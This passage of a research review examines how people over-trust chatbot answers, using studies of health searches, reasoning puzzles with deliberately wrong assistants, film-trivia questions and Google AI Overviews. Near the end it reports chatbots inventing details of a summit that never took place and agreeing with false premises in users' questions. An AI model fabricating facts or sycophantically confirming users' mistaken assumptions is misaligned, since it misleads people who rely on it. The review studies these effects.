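| Does melatonin help treat and prevent jet lag? | Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.82 | 5.41 |

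Participants became more confident on all four questions, but more accurate on only two. Their answers also shifted towards "yes" on every question, from about half "yes" overall beforehand to 86% afterwards. This made them more accurate when the treatment worked and less accurate when it did not. The shift could arise because sources tend to describe treatments favourably, or because people look for support for the answer a question implies, but four questions are too few to tell these explanations apart.

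The chatbot was not solely responsible for the fall in accuracy on two of the questions. Most participants used both tools on those questions, and only 14% and 5% used the chatbot alone. Mayerhofer and colleagues found misplaced trust in both tools, but particularly in the chatbot, where ease of use and "seemingly perfect answers" attracted participants. Most people's first answers were also little more than guesses, so accuracy fell because people replaced lucky guesses with wrong answers they were confident in, not because they gave up something they knew.

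### Cues that take the place of checking

Few people in these studies accepted everything they read, but participants often judged answers by features that are quick to see and only loosely related to accuracy. In the health sessions, five participants focused on bold headings or highlighted phrases, and four went straight to the closing summary. Three looked for words such as "doctor" or "blood test" and treated them as a signal to act.

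Six looked at the first few lines to see whether the chatbot had understood them, and felt more confident if it restated their question accurately. This is a reasonable way to catch a misunderstanding, but an accurate restatement is little evidence that the rest of the answer is right. The check is particularly unhelpful if the question contains a mistake. If the reply to the woman at the restaurant begins by repeating her mistake about the 23:40, it may reassure her when it should have corrected her.

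Some of the students Choi and colleagues interviewed rephrased a question and trusted the answer if it stayed the same. This check would have exposed the error when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one researcher's birthday, but it would miss a mistake that the model repeats every time or that the user includes in every version of the question.

Professionals also use shortcuts when they check a model's output. Of the 18 data-visualisation practitioners in *Vibe Analysis* (2026), eight looked for visible errors, which one called "the sniff test". Four ran the code the model had written, three compared the output with the raw data and two consulted trusted outside sources. Unlike the other three methods, the sniff test cannot reveal an error in output that looks fine.

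In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) analysed written answers from 890 people in a US survey run in May 2025. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they already knew. The researchers point out that these users may not check output if its only errors are hard to spot. A quarter of the respondents described comparing answers with other sources, which can catch a plausible error unless the other source contains the same one.

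### When people check, and when they only say so

Most people in these studies said they checked answers more carefully when more was at stake. Nine of the interviewees in Zhan and colleagues' study decided how much to check on this basis, and respondents in the US survey mentioned work, clients and fear of embarrassment. Checking less when the stakes seem low saves effort, but people can still pick up false beliefs from answers they consider trivial and may later repeat those beliefs to someone who takes them seriously.

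Others didn't check answers because checking took extra time. One respondent in the US survey wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Another had checked at first but grew more trusting with use. Some trusted chatbots because they believed the answers came from information on the web. Trust-driven distortion can occur under these conditions, but the survey did not record whether the answers these people accepted were wrong.

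Estimates of how many people check AI output vary widely. In the US survey, 75% of those who answered the question said they checked at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, put open-ended questions to 192 people, mostly employed adults in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. In that study, 38% said they always verified information, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. They also cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

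The surveys asked different people different questions, and "checking" can mean several things. In the US survey, some respondents meant searching for a second source, while others meant reading the text for grammar and tone. Someone who checks only grammar and tone can truthfully say they check everything and still accept every false statement.

Some people also give contradictory accounts. Ryser and colleagues found participants who said they always verified output but also said they relied uncritically on AI-written summaries. They may have sincerely believed both, since someone who thinks of a summary as a shorter version of their own document, rather than as new information, may never consider checking it. After the survey showed an example of a hallucination, one respondent became worried about the many texts they had already had summarised.

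In New York, the young people in Xu and colleagues' study repeatedly described AI as a "starting point", but often adopted its answers as their own. A 24-year-old whom the researchers call Talia described Google's Bard chatbot this way when she talked about using it to find case studies for work. When Bard gave her a case she had never heard of, she doubted her own knowledge instead of suspecting that Bard had made it up. Participants in Bangalore were more open about copying. One pasted quiz questions into ChatGPT, got six out of ten right and kept using it because "at least you're getting six". This participant over-relied on ChatGPT without necessarily believing its answers.

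The health study found a similar gap using a questionnaire. Before the sessions, participants completed a 19-item scale of how well they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking, and scored 16 on average. During the sessions, they described considerable difficulty with all three. People with high scores can still find a task hard, but the questionnaire results showed little sign of the problems that Ramesh and colleagues saw when people started typing.

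### What people can and cannot report

One detailed account is enough to show that someone trusted a chatbot over their own knowledge. Interviews also reveal reasons that a record of behaviour would miss. For example, one person might copy an answer because they trust it, and another because they are running out of time on a quiz. Think-aloud sessions add the order of events, such as a forgotten symptom, then a rough guess, then an explanation that the chatbot keeps repeating.

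Interviews cannot show how common these episodes are, and even the larger surveys are only a rough guide. The US survey drew on a nationally representative sample of 1,503 people, but only 951 answered the question about checking, and the researchers set aside 61 of those answers as irrelevant. Surveys also rely on people's own reports of whether they check, however good the sample. Later studies examine chat records for visible checking.

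People's explanations are also weak evidence of cause. The student who cited ChatGPT's neutrality might have used it just as much if they had thought it biased, because it was quicker. In the survey by Zhan and colleagues, people who verified every response tended to use ChatGPT less after a deceptive answer. Checking may have shown them more errors, or they may have done both because they were already suspicious.

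Survey questions can also change the answers. Some of the people who told Ryser and colleagues that hallucinations had greatly reduced their trust seem to have lost it while filling in the survey. After seeing the example, one wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The reaction is real, but it is weak evidence of how the person treated AI before the survey.

In these accounts, users discover errors when something outside the conversation reveals them: code fails to run, a reference turns out not to exist, a colleague objects, or the user already knows better. In Ryser and colleagues' study, 14% of participants were unsure whether they had ever come across a hallucination. One of them wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

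Because Mayerhofer and colleagues knew the right answers, they could identify mistaken beliefs that participants had not noticed. After searching, 19 of the 22 participants wrongly answered that traction helps low back pain. Average confidence was 5.5 out of 7, so most of them would probably have told an interviewer that the search had gone well.

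## Reasoning puzzles with an assistant that was sometimes wrong

Researchers can catch errors that interviews miss by planting them and counting how many end up in people's answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. They chose at random when it would be wrong, so they could measure how its errors affected people's answers. It is harder to show that people accepted the errors because they trusted the chatbot, or that they believed what they submitted.

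### A tempting wrong answer

The puzzles come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people question the first answer that comes to mind. The best-known item asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes the psychologists Kahneman and Frederick, who found that almost everyone they asked was at first inclined to say 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

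Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, used seven reworded puzzles of this kind. Participants typed in their answers, and those with access to the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, could consult it or ignore it on each puzzle. Hidden instructions, which varied at random from puzzle to puzzle, made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases. If instructed to give the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, it would have confidently said 10 cents.

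The planted error was therefore the same mistake many people make without help. Someone who opened the chat and then answered 10 cents may have copied the chatbot or may already have had that answer in mind.

### Right and wrong advice

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. The 121 who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The other 238, who could use the chatbot, got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was faulty. Both of these figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which they never opened the chat. When they did open it, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

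The researchers treat the gap between 71.0% and 31.5% as the distinctive sign of "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. But almost any use of advice would produce a gap. People who checked every answer carefully but sometimes missed a mistake would also do better with right advice than with wrong advice.

Compared with the unaided baseline, right advice raised accuracy by 25.2 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3. Since the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people who had it got roughly 51% right overall, slightly more than people working alone. If people used it in the same way, it would help on balance as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. This threshold is low partly because the puzzles are hard. People working alone get most of them wrong, which leaves fewer right answers for wrong advice to change.

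### How many errors the chatbot added

Participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it was faulty, and gave its wrong answer on 79.8% of those:

0.528 × 0.798 ≈ 0.421

On about 42% of all the faulty puzzles, participants consulted the chatbot and then gave its wrong answer, yet accuracy fell by only 14.3 points.

| For every 100 puzzles with a faulty chatbot | Number |
|---|---|
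| Participant opened the chat | 52.8 |
| Participant opened the chat and gave its wrong answer | 42.1 |
| Wrong answers in total | 68.5 |
| Wrong answers expected from people working alone | 54.2 |
| Extra wrong answers | 14.3 |

On balance, the chatbot added about one wrong answer for every three that matched its own. Participants would probably have got many of the rest wrong anyway. Some seem to have been like Anna in the earlier example, who happened to make the same mistakes as her assistant, and others like Ben, who gave up right answers.

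The figure of 14.3 is the net loss of right answers after subtracting rescues, in which the chatbot's faulty explanation led someone to spot a flaw and find an answer they would otherwise have missed. Participants who opened the chat rejected its wrong answer on only about 11 of every 100 puzzles, so there were at most about 11 rescues per 100. If the chatbot affected only the people who opened it, they lost between 14 and 25 right answers per 100 puzzles, which would account for between a third and three-fifths of the 42 wrong answers they shared with it.

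The assumption looks reasonable because participants must have got at least 44% of the puzzles right when they left the chat closed, which is close to the 45.8% for people who had no chatbot.

A more unusual planted error would distinguish people who copied the chatbot from people who made the same mistake on their own. If the chatbot said that the ball cost 37 cents, anyone who gave that answer would almost certainly have got it from the chatbot. But people might reject such an odd answer more often, so the results would be less informative about how they respond to plausible mistakes.

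### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 people as long as they liked. Everyone had access to the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle, which served as the unaided baseline. The time limit lowered accuracy on that puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%.

People with a time limit opened the chatbot slightly less often than people without one (on 49.9% of puzzles, against 53.9%). Once they had opened it, they gave its wrong answers about as often as people with no limit did (72.3% against 74.6%), but gave its right answers less often (67.4% against 80.3%), perhaps because some of them ran out of time.

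The chatbot could still make up for the lack of time when it was accurate. Under the time limit, people who used it at least twice got 71.3% right when it was accurate and 12.1% when it was faulty. These people had chosen to use it, so the figures reflect their own characteristics as well as the chatbot's effect.

Study 3 tested whether people would catch more errors if they had a reason to. Of its 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither payment nor feedback. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

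| Accuracy | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot accurate | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot faulty | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Points lost when the chatbot was faulty | 11.7 | 18.7 |

The last row weakens the case that payment and feedback protected people against bad advice. They made people better at the puzzles in general, including the one done alone, but people still did much worse with a faulty chatbot than without it. This drop was larger than for people without payment or feedback, although each person did only one unaided puzzle and the difference could easily be due to chance. People with payment and feedback may have rejected more wrong answers partly because they more often worked out the right one.

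Payment and feedback always came together, so the study can't separate their effects. The money may have made people try harder, and the feedback may have taught them that the chatbot made mistakes.

### A test with feedback alone

No one appears to have published an exact replication, but Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback without varying payment. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, they had students answer 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then gave them advice on five. Some students got the advice by chatting with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

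In their third experiment, with 420 students, the model was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. Half the students saw the correct answer after each question. On the fifth question, the model always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers chose a question that the student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Every switch therefore meant giving up a right answer, which removes the problem of shared mistakes.

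| Students who switched to the wrong answer after chatting | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students who got no feedback treated the two models much alike, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Feedback protected students from a model with a bad record, but it also seems to have made them more vulnerable to one with a good record, since 67% of the students who saw that record gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of.

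Other students saw only a single line stating the model's answer. Across all conditions, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Arguments seem to matter, and some of the people who followed Shaw and Nave's chatbot may have found its explanation convincing.

The two set-ups differ in ways that make the rates hard to compare. Jones and colleagues' students had to hear out a model's attempt to persuade them, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants asked for help only when they wanted it. The topic of the fifth question also affected how many students switched. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the researchers chose a question that each student was unsure about, and about nine in ten switched regardless of the model's record. People mostly consult chatbots about things they are unsure of, so that experiment may be closer to ordinary use in that respect.

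### Who followed the wrong advice

After the puzzles, Shaw and Nave's participants filled in questionnaires on their trust in AI and their need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Trust was the most consistent predictor. In Study 1, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher had 3.47 times the odds of following wrong advice once they had opened the chat. From a baseline of 80%, that would raise the chance of following it to about 93%. People whose fluid intelligence was one standard deviation higher had 0.23 times the odds, which would lower the chance from 80% to about 48%.

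The results for need for cognition were less clear. People who scored higher opened the chat less often and solved more of the puzzles on which the assistant was wrong, but those who opened it were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. In Study 2, neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice, while trust still did. In the three studies combined, people who scored higher on either measure tended to resist wrong advice more.

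These correlations don't show that trust made people follow the chatbot, because participants rated their trust after the puzzles. Someone who noticed that 10 cents couldn't be right would have rejected the answer and might then have given a lower trust rating than someone who missed the error. Spotting errors could therefore explain both the rejection and the low trust.

Something else could also cause both. For example, people who dislike arithmetic may be glad to hand it over and may also think well of the software that does it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that even people who aren't inclined to trust may accept an output without checking it when a task demands more time or mental capacity than they have.

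A researcher could get better evidence by changing how much people trust a system before they use it. Jones and colleagues came close to this by assigning the model's record at random. When students received feedback, the record changed how reliable they thought the model was (in the first experiment) and how often they followed it. Students who saw only one-line answers were also more likely to follow a model with a good record (25% against 6%), but they may simply have learned that its answers were usually right. That is a much narrower belief than the trust in AI that Shaw and Nave's questionnaire measured.

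Noticing errors isn't always enough to change what people do. In the second experiment, students got no feedback. They rated the model that had made four errors as being wrong more often than the model that had been right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both just as readily.

### Cognitive surrender and the calculator

Shaw and Nave build on the common idea that people have two ways of thinking, a fast and intuitive System 1 and a slow and deliberate System 2. They add AI as System 3, a source of reasoning outside the brain. In cognitive surrender, a person defers judgement, effort and responsibility to System 3 and takes its answer as their own. Shaw and Nave see this as a broader dependence than automation bias, which they associate with particular errors.

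They contrast surrender with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one part of a task but stays in charge of the reasoning. A calculator is their standard example. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that people who surrender adopt the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred".

Offloading and surrender differ in what the user does, not in the tool. Someone who works out that the ball's price x must satisfy x + (x + 1) = 1.10 and asks a chatbot to solve for x has offloaded the algebra, while someone who pastes in the whole puzzle and copies the reply has surrendered. Students who hand over the reasoning get no practice at it, and *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses this distinction to explain why students retained less of their maths with generative AI, when calculators and spreadsheets had caused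 no such decline.

The definitions distinguish surrender from offloading more clearly than the experiments do. When participants opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong, the researchers counted it as surrender if they gave the chatbot's answer, and as offloading if they rejected it and gave the right one. Across the three studies, 73.2% of these cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, participants rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one.

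These labels describe how a person thought, but the researchers inferred them from the person's answers. A participant who thinks hard, arrives at 10 cents and asks the chatbot to confirm that answer counts as having surrendered. One who ignores the chatbot's answer and solves the puzzle alone still counts as having offloaded.

The measure can also change for reasons unrelated to scrutiny. Shaw and Nave report that time pressure increased surrender relative to offloading. Much of that change came from people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer but then failed to find the right one, and so no longer counted as offloading.

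Surrender, as the researchers define it, can be sensible. The participants did not know that the chatbot had hidden instructions, and someone who expects it to solve puzzles better than they can has good reason to use its answer. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Dolan (2026) quotes Shaw as saying that "the key issue is calibration", meaning whether people can tell when the AI is helping them think. Shaw cautions that structured puzzles are not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

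### Submitting an answer and believing it

Shaw and Nave's participants may have submitted answers they didn't believe, like the woman who planned around a train time she doubted. Someone who thinks the chatbot's answer has a 40% chance of being right and their own guess has a 20% chance should submit the chatbot's answer, especially if a right answer earns 20 cents.

The confidence ratings suggest that many participants did think their answers were right. In Study 1, average confidence was 77.0% among people with the chatbot and 65.3% among people working alone. This 11.7-point difference was about twice the difference in accuracy. However, each person gave one rating for all seven puzzles, so the higher confidence may have come mainly from the answers that the chatbot got right.

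In Study 3, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, before any feedback. Confidence averaged 82.2% with the chatbot available and 77.5% without it, and was about the same whether the chatbot was accurate or faulty. This is better evidence that wrong answers felt right, but the averages include puzzles where people never opened the chat. Many of those who settled on the tempting answer without the chat were probably just as sure of it.

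Jones and colleagues recorded each student's confidence before and after the advice, which comes closer to measuring a change of belief. On the last question of the first experiment, students went from nearly guessing to being fairly sure of their answers. Their average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice can also make people less willing to admit that they have no answer, even when the advice is wrong.

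None of these ratings measure whether a false belief lasted. Jones and colleagues gave students a full list of correct answers at the end of the session, and Shaw and Nave also debriefed their participants before they left. Debriefing people after deceiving them is right, but it meant that nobody could test them a week later to see who still believed the wrong answers.

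## Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

It is sensible to follow an adviser that is usually right, even though this sometimes leads to a wrong answer. If the woman at the restaurant has had correct train times from her assistant on 99 evenings out of 100, she has little reason to doubt it on the hundredth. The philosophical paper *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) notes that AI systems increasingly outperform human experts, and argues that people should weigh a system's view together with all their other evidence. Someone with no other evidence would then mostly go along with the system. Raees and Papangelis point out that people who follow a highly accurate system on everything may do well without judging its advice at all. A high follow rate therefore doesn't prove distortion on its own.

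Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* by using an assistant that was nearly always wrong. They also measured suspension of judgement, or declining to answer because one does not know. The usual measures that Ibrahim and colleagues list, such as how often people switch to the advice, omit this because they only compare one answer with another.

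### Six questions about films

The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total and asked everyone the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. People rarely write about such details online, so a language model is likely to make up an answer. For example, a character in *Joseph: King of Dreams* has a pet cat, but when the researchers asked their model, Step 3.5 Flash, what the pet was, its replies included a monkey, a falcon and a dove.

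Participants could leave any question unanswered. Two of the researchers read the responses and counted blanks, random typing and phrases such as "I don't know" as suspension. They counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer, so the measure doesn't distinguish guesses from firm beliefs. Some blanks may have come from people who were bored rather than careful.

In Study 1a, with 314 people, those without the assistant suspended judgement on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. The assistant failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers replaced it with three stored replies per question and showed one at random to anyone who asked. In that study, people suspended judgement on 44% of the questions without the assistant and 3% with it.

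Studies 2 to 4 used the same stored replies. The researchers randomly varied whether people had the assistant and whether they were playing for money.

| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
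| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* led with the fall from 44% to 3%, the largest of the five. The fall was much smaller in Study 2, where people without the assistant rarely suspended judgement. Participants there rated their confidence after every question, and the researchers suspect that this encouraged them to guess.

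With no money at stake, people without the assistant gave about 45 wrong answers per 100 questions, averaged over Studies 2 to 4, while people with it gave about 89. On balance, about 26 of the extra errors replaced an "I don't know" and 18 replaced a right answer, so some people gave up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

The stored replies also allow a rough check on how many people copied the assistant. Two of the 18 replies were acceptable under the researchers' answer key, one saying that the turtle was green and the other that a football team's kit was white. Someone who copied every reply would therefore get about 11% right on average. Participants with no money at stake got between 7% and 11%. The researchers do not report how often participants followed the assistant, but those who ignored it would presumably have been right about 27% of the time, so there can't have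 been many of them.

### What payment changed

Participants in the paid groups won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Unlike Shaw and Nave, the researchers varied payment without also giving feedback.

Payment made people rely on the assistant less. In Study 2 they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in Study 3 on 4.5 instead of 5.3. Payment also raised accuracy with the assistant by 5 to 7 percentage points in Studies 2, 3 and 4. Asking less often cannot explain the gain in Study 4, where the advice appeared automatically, so people must have rejected more of what they saw. They may have thought harder or looked up the answer elsewhere, which the researchers did not record.

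Even so, people who had the assistant and were playing for money did worse than people who had neither. They also suspended judgement far less often than people without the assistant.

The researchers predicted that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that having the assistant would weaken this effect. In Study 3, payment raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 9 points without the assistant and by 6 points with it. This difference was in the predicted direction but could easily be due to chance, as could the difference in Study 2. In Study 4, the difference went slightly the other way.

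Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that payment and the assistant acted largely independently, but this holds only if the effects are measured in percentage points. In relative terms, payment raised suspension in Study 3 by less than a third without the assistant (from 31.7% to 40.7%) and more than fourfold with it (from 1.7% to 7.8%). The interaction estimate in Study 3 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −11 to +5 points, so the assistant may have weakened the effect of payment somewhat even though no interaction was detected.

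### What the advice cost

The payment rule makes it possible to work out when someone should answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

This is above zero only when p is more than 50%. A person who is less sure than that should decline.

The accuracy figures appear to cover all six questions, not only the ones people answered, which matters for comparing the groups' earnings. If they excluded unanswered questions, anyone who declined all six would have no accuracy score, yet Study 2's accuracy analysis includes all 812 participants.

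In the paid groups of Study 2, people without the assistant got 33.4% right and declined 21.1%, which leaves 45.5% wrong. People with it got 17.3% right and declined 1.8%, which leaves 80.9% wrong. Their average results per question were:

- without the assistant: 10 × (0.334 − 0.455) ≈ −1.2 cents
- with the assistant: 10 × (0.173 − 0.809) ≈ −6.4 cents

Over six questions, the loss is about 7 cents without the assistant and 38 cents with it, so both groups would have done better by leaving every question blank.

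### False belief or lower standards

People might answer more questions because they feel surer, or because they settle for less certainty. Suppose someone answers only when they are at least 50% sure. If the assistant's reply raises their confidence from 30% to 75%, they will answer without having lowered their standard. Marcoccia and colleagues favour the explanation that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough, but their confidence ratings fit the simpler explanation, that people feel surer, at least as well.

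In Study 2, when no money was at stake, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without the assistant and 75.9 with it. In the paid groups, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. If we treat 73.5 as a 73.5% chance of being right, people with the assistant could expect to gain about 4.7 cents a question by answering. Answering was therefore sensible given what they believed, but they lost 6.4 cents a question because the advice was bad.

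By the same reckoning, the people without the assistant were the ones who took poor bets. Their average confidence was well below the break-even point of 50, yet they answered 79% of the questions. But averages can hide a lot of variation, and few people treat a confidence scale as an exact probability. A better test would compare equally confident people with and without the assistant to see which group declined to answer more often.

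In all five experiments, people with the assistant were less cautious in the sense that they answered questions they would otherwise have left blank. Study 2 adds good evidence of false belief, because people who only wanted something to type had no reason to rate their answers at 75. None of the experiments shows that people came to accept a lower standard of certainty. The researchers did not measure trust, so these false beliefs may or may not be trust-driven distortions. They list trust, fluency and fewer perceived downsides to committing to an answer as explanations still to be tested.

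### An adviser with no warning label

The researchers argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the fall in suspension of judgment can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. However, nobody had told the participants which model the assistant was or that it was bad at these questions. Like Shaw and Nave's participants, they could reasonably have expected right answers. The design clearly shows the harm of following the assistant, but the objection that deferring to it was rational still stands.

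Leading models of the time would often have met that expectation. The researchers put the six questions to three of them in July 2026. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave acceptable answers to five, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to at least three. With assistants like these, people would probably have got more questions right than they did alone. The loss of accuracy therefore reflects the choice of a weak model and very obscure questions. The fall in suspension might well be just as large with a better model, but the researchers note that nobody has tested this.

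A warning might not have helped much. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received "over 21" or "under 21" recommendations from an AI system, and some also got information about its accuracy. This information brought their estimates of how often "over 21" was right closer to the truth, but hardly changed how they updated their own judgements. But it also made the system seem more accurate than participants without it thought, so a warning that a system is usually wrong could have a stronger effect.

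In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about YouTube videos no longer than five minutes. Some participants had an assistant that was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible wrong answers in the third. Those who had not watched the relevant part of the video then got only about 20% right, roughly 30 points below people who had neither watched it nor had an assistant. Among those who had watched it, the drop was between 5 and 9 points. People chose whether to watch, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 throughout, even though participants could have checked an answer in a few minutes at most.

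People who already have an answer can be much harder to mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help switched to a wrong answer in only 1.7% of the cases where they started with the right one. The rate rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. Most participants in the film studies did not have a right answer to begin with.

An assistant could also decline questions it is likely to get wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people making personal finance decisions respond to a system that sometimes withholds advice. The system withheld advice at random, and the advice it gave was always appropriate. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of its advice than they did from a system that always answered, while people who didn't consider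 themselves experts tended to accept less. Greater acceptance is welcome when the advice is good, as it was here. But if a system declines often and is still sometimes wrong, people who think they know the subject might find its remaining errors more convincing.

### Advice that nobody asked for

In the first four experiments, people could avoid the advice by not asking for it. In Study 4 the advice appeared beside every question, and the results were almost the same as in Study 3, as might be expected, since people in Study 3 had asked for advice on most questions anyway. The result still rules out the idea that suspension of judgment falls only among people who seek help. Some participants may have assumed that the researchers meant them to use the text, which would make them more willing to copy it than they would be elsewhere.

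Google shows AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model, above the ordinary results of many searches. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, against 9.5% of the rest. People who type a question often don't know the answer, so the summaries appear most often for searches where people could honestly start by saying "I don't know".

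These summaries are far more reliable than the assistant in the film studies. Of the 98,020 claims the researchers checked, 11% lacked support in the pages cited for them. About 4% conflicted with those pages, and for the other 7% the researchers found nothing relevant in the text they could retrieve. An unsupported claim can still be true. Accepting the summary will therefore leave people better informed in most searches, and the harm comes from the minority of claims that are wrong, which they have no particular reason to suspect.

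Few people follow the links that would let them check an AI overview. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. The adults clicked on a source cited in an overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of those visits, compared with 16% of visits to pages without an overview. Many may have stopped because they had found a correct answer, but browsing records don't show whether the answers were correct.

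A summary's position can also matter. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people Amazon product descriptions along with customer reviews and an AI summary, some of them altered to be positive or negative. The summary influenced opinions more when people read it before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more. These were opinions about dog leashes and bin bags, which have no right answer, but Google also puts its AI summary first.

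## Questions with a false assumption and assistants that agree

Unlike the mistakes in the puzzle and film experiments, which came from the assistant, those in misleading distortion start with the user's question. The assistant can strengthen them without adding a false statement of its own. When it answers as if the question's assumption were true, the user may treat the reply as independent confirmation, although it partly repeats what they typed.

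People often don't notice that their question is one-sided. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe research by Leung and Urminsky in which people searched the web for terms such as "caffeine health risks" without recognising the slant, when "caffeine health effects" would have given them a fuller picture. A chatbot can write new text to fit the question, whereas a search engine can only select from existing pages.

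### A summit that never took place

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, asked four chatbots about things that do not exist. One question was about an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels in April 2025. Gemini described the event and listed its outcomes. It cited credible pages on related topics, but none covered the summit. Mistral's Le Chat replied that there was no such event.

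Le Chat answered a question about an invented UNESCO charter on AI education by stating that UNESCO had adopted it in May 2025. Gemini correctly answered that the charter did not exist, but then listed changes anyway.

Three academics from the research team judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Not all of them noticed that Gemini had accepted the imaginary summit, and none objected to its list of changes to the imaginary charter. They knew the purpose of the study, so someone who believed in the summit would probably have been even less suspicious. Opening the references might not have revealed the error, because the cited pages were real and on a relevant subject.

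The study covered only a handful of questions and used models from 2025, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

### How much agreement should count

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a reply should change someone's mind. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of this reply if the claim is true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false)

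Suppose the woman at the restaurant is 60% sure that her last train leaves at 23:40. The odds that she is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. She asks the assistant whether she has the time right, and it agrees. If she thinks the assistant is four times as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong, the odds rise to 1.5 × 4 = 6, and her confidence rises to 6 ÷ 7, or about 86%.

But if the assistant would have agreed either way, she learns nothing from its agreement. The two chances are equal, so her odds stay at 1.5 and she should still be 60% sure.

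An assistant could also fall between these extremes. Suppose it agrees automatically half the time and judges the claim otherwise. When it does judge, it agrees with 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones.

| Assistant | Agrees if she is right | Agrees if she is wrong | Her confidence if it agrees | Her confidence if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always judges the claim | 80% | 20% | 86% | 27% |
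| Agrees automatically half the time | 90% | 60% | 69% | 27% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 60% | It never disagrees |

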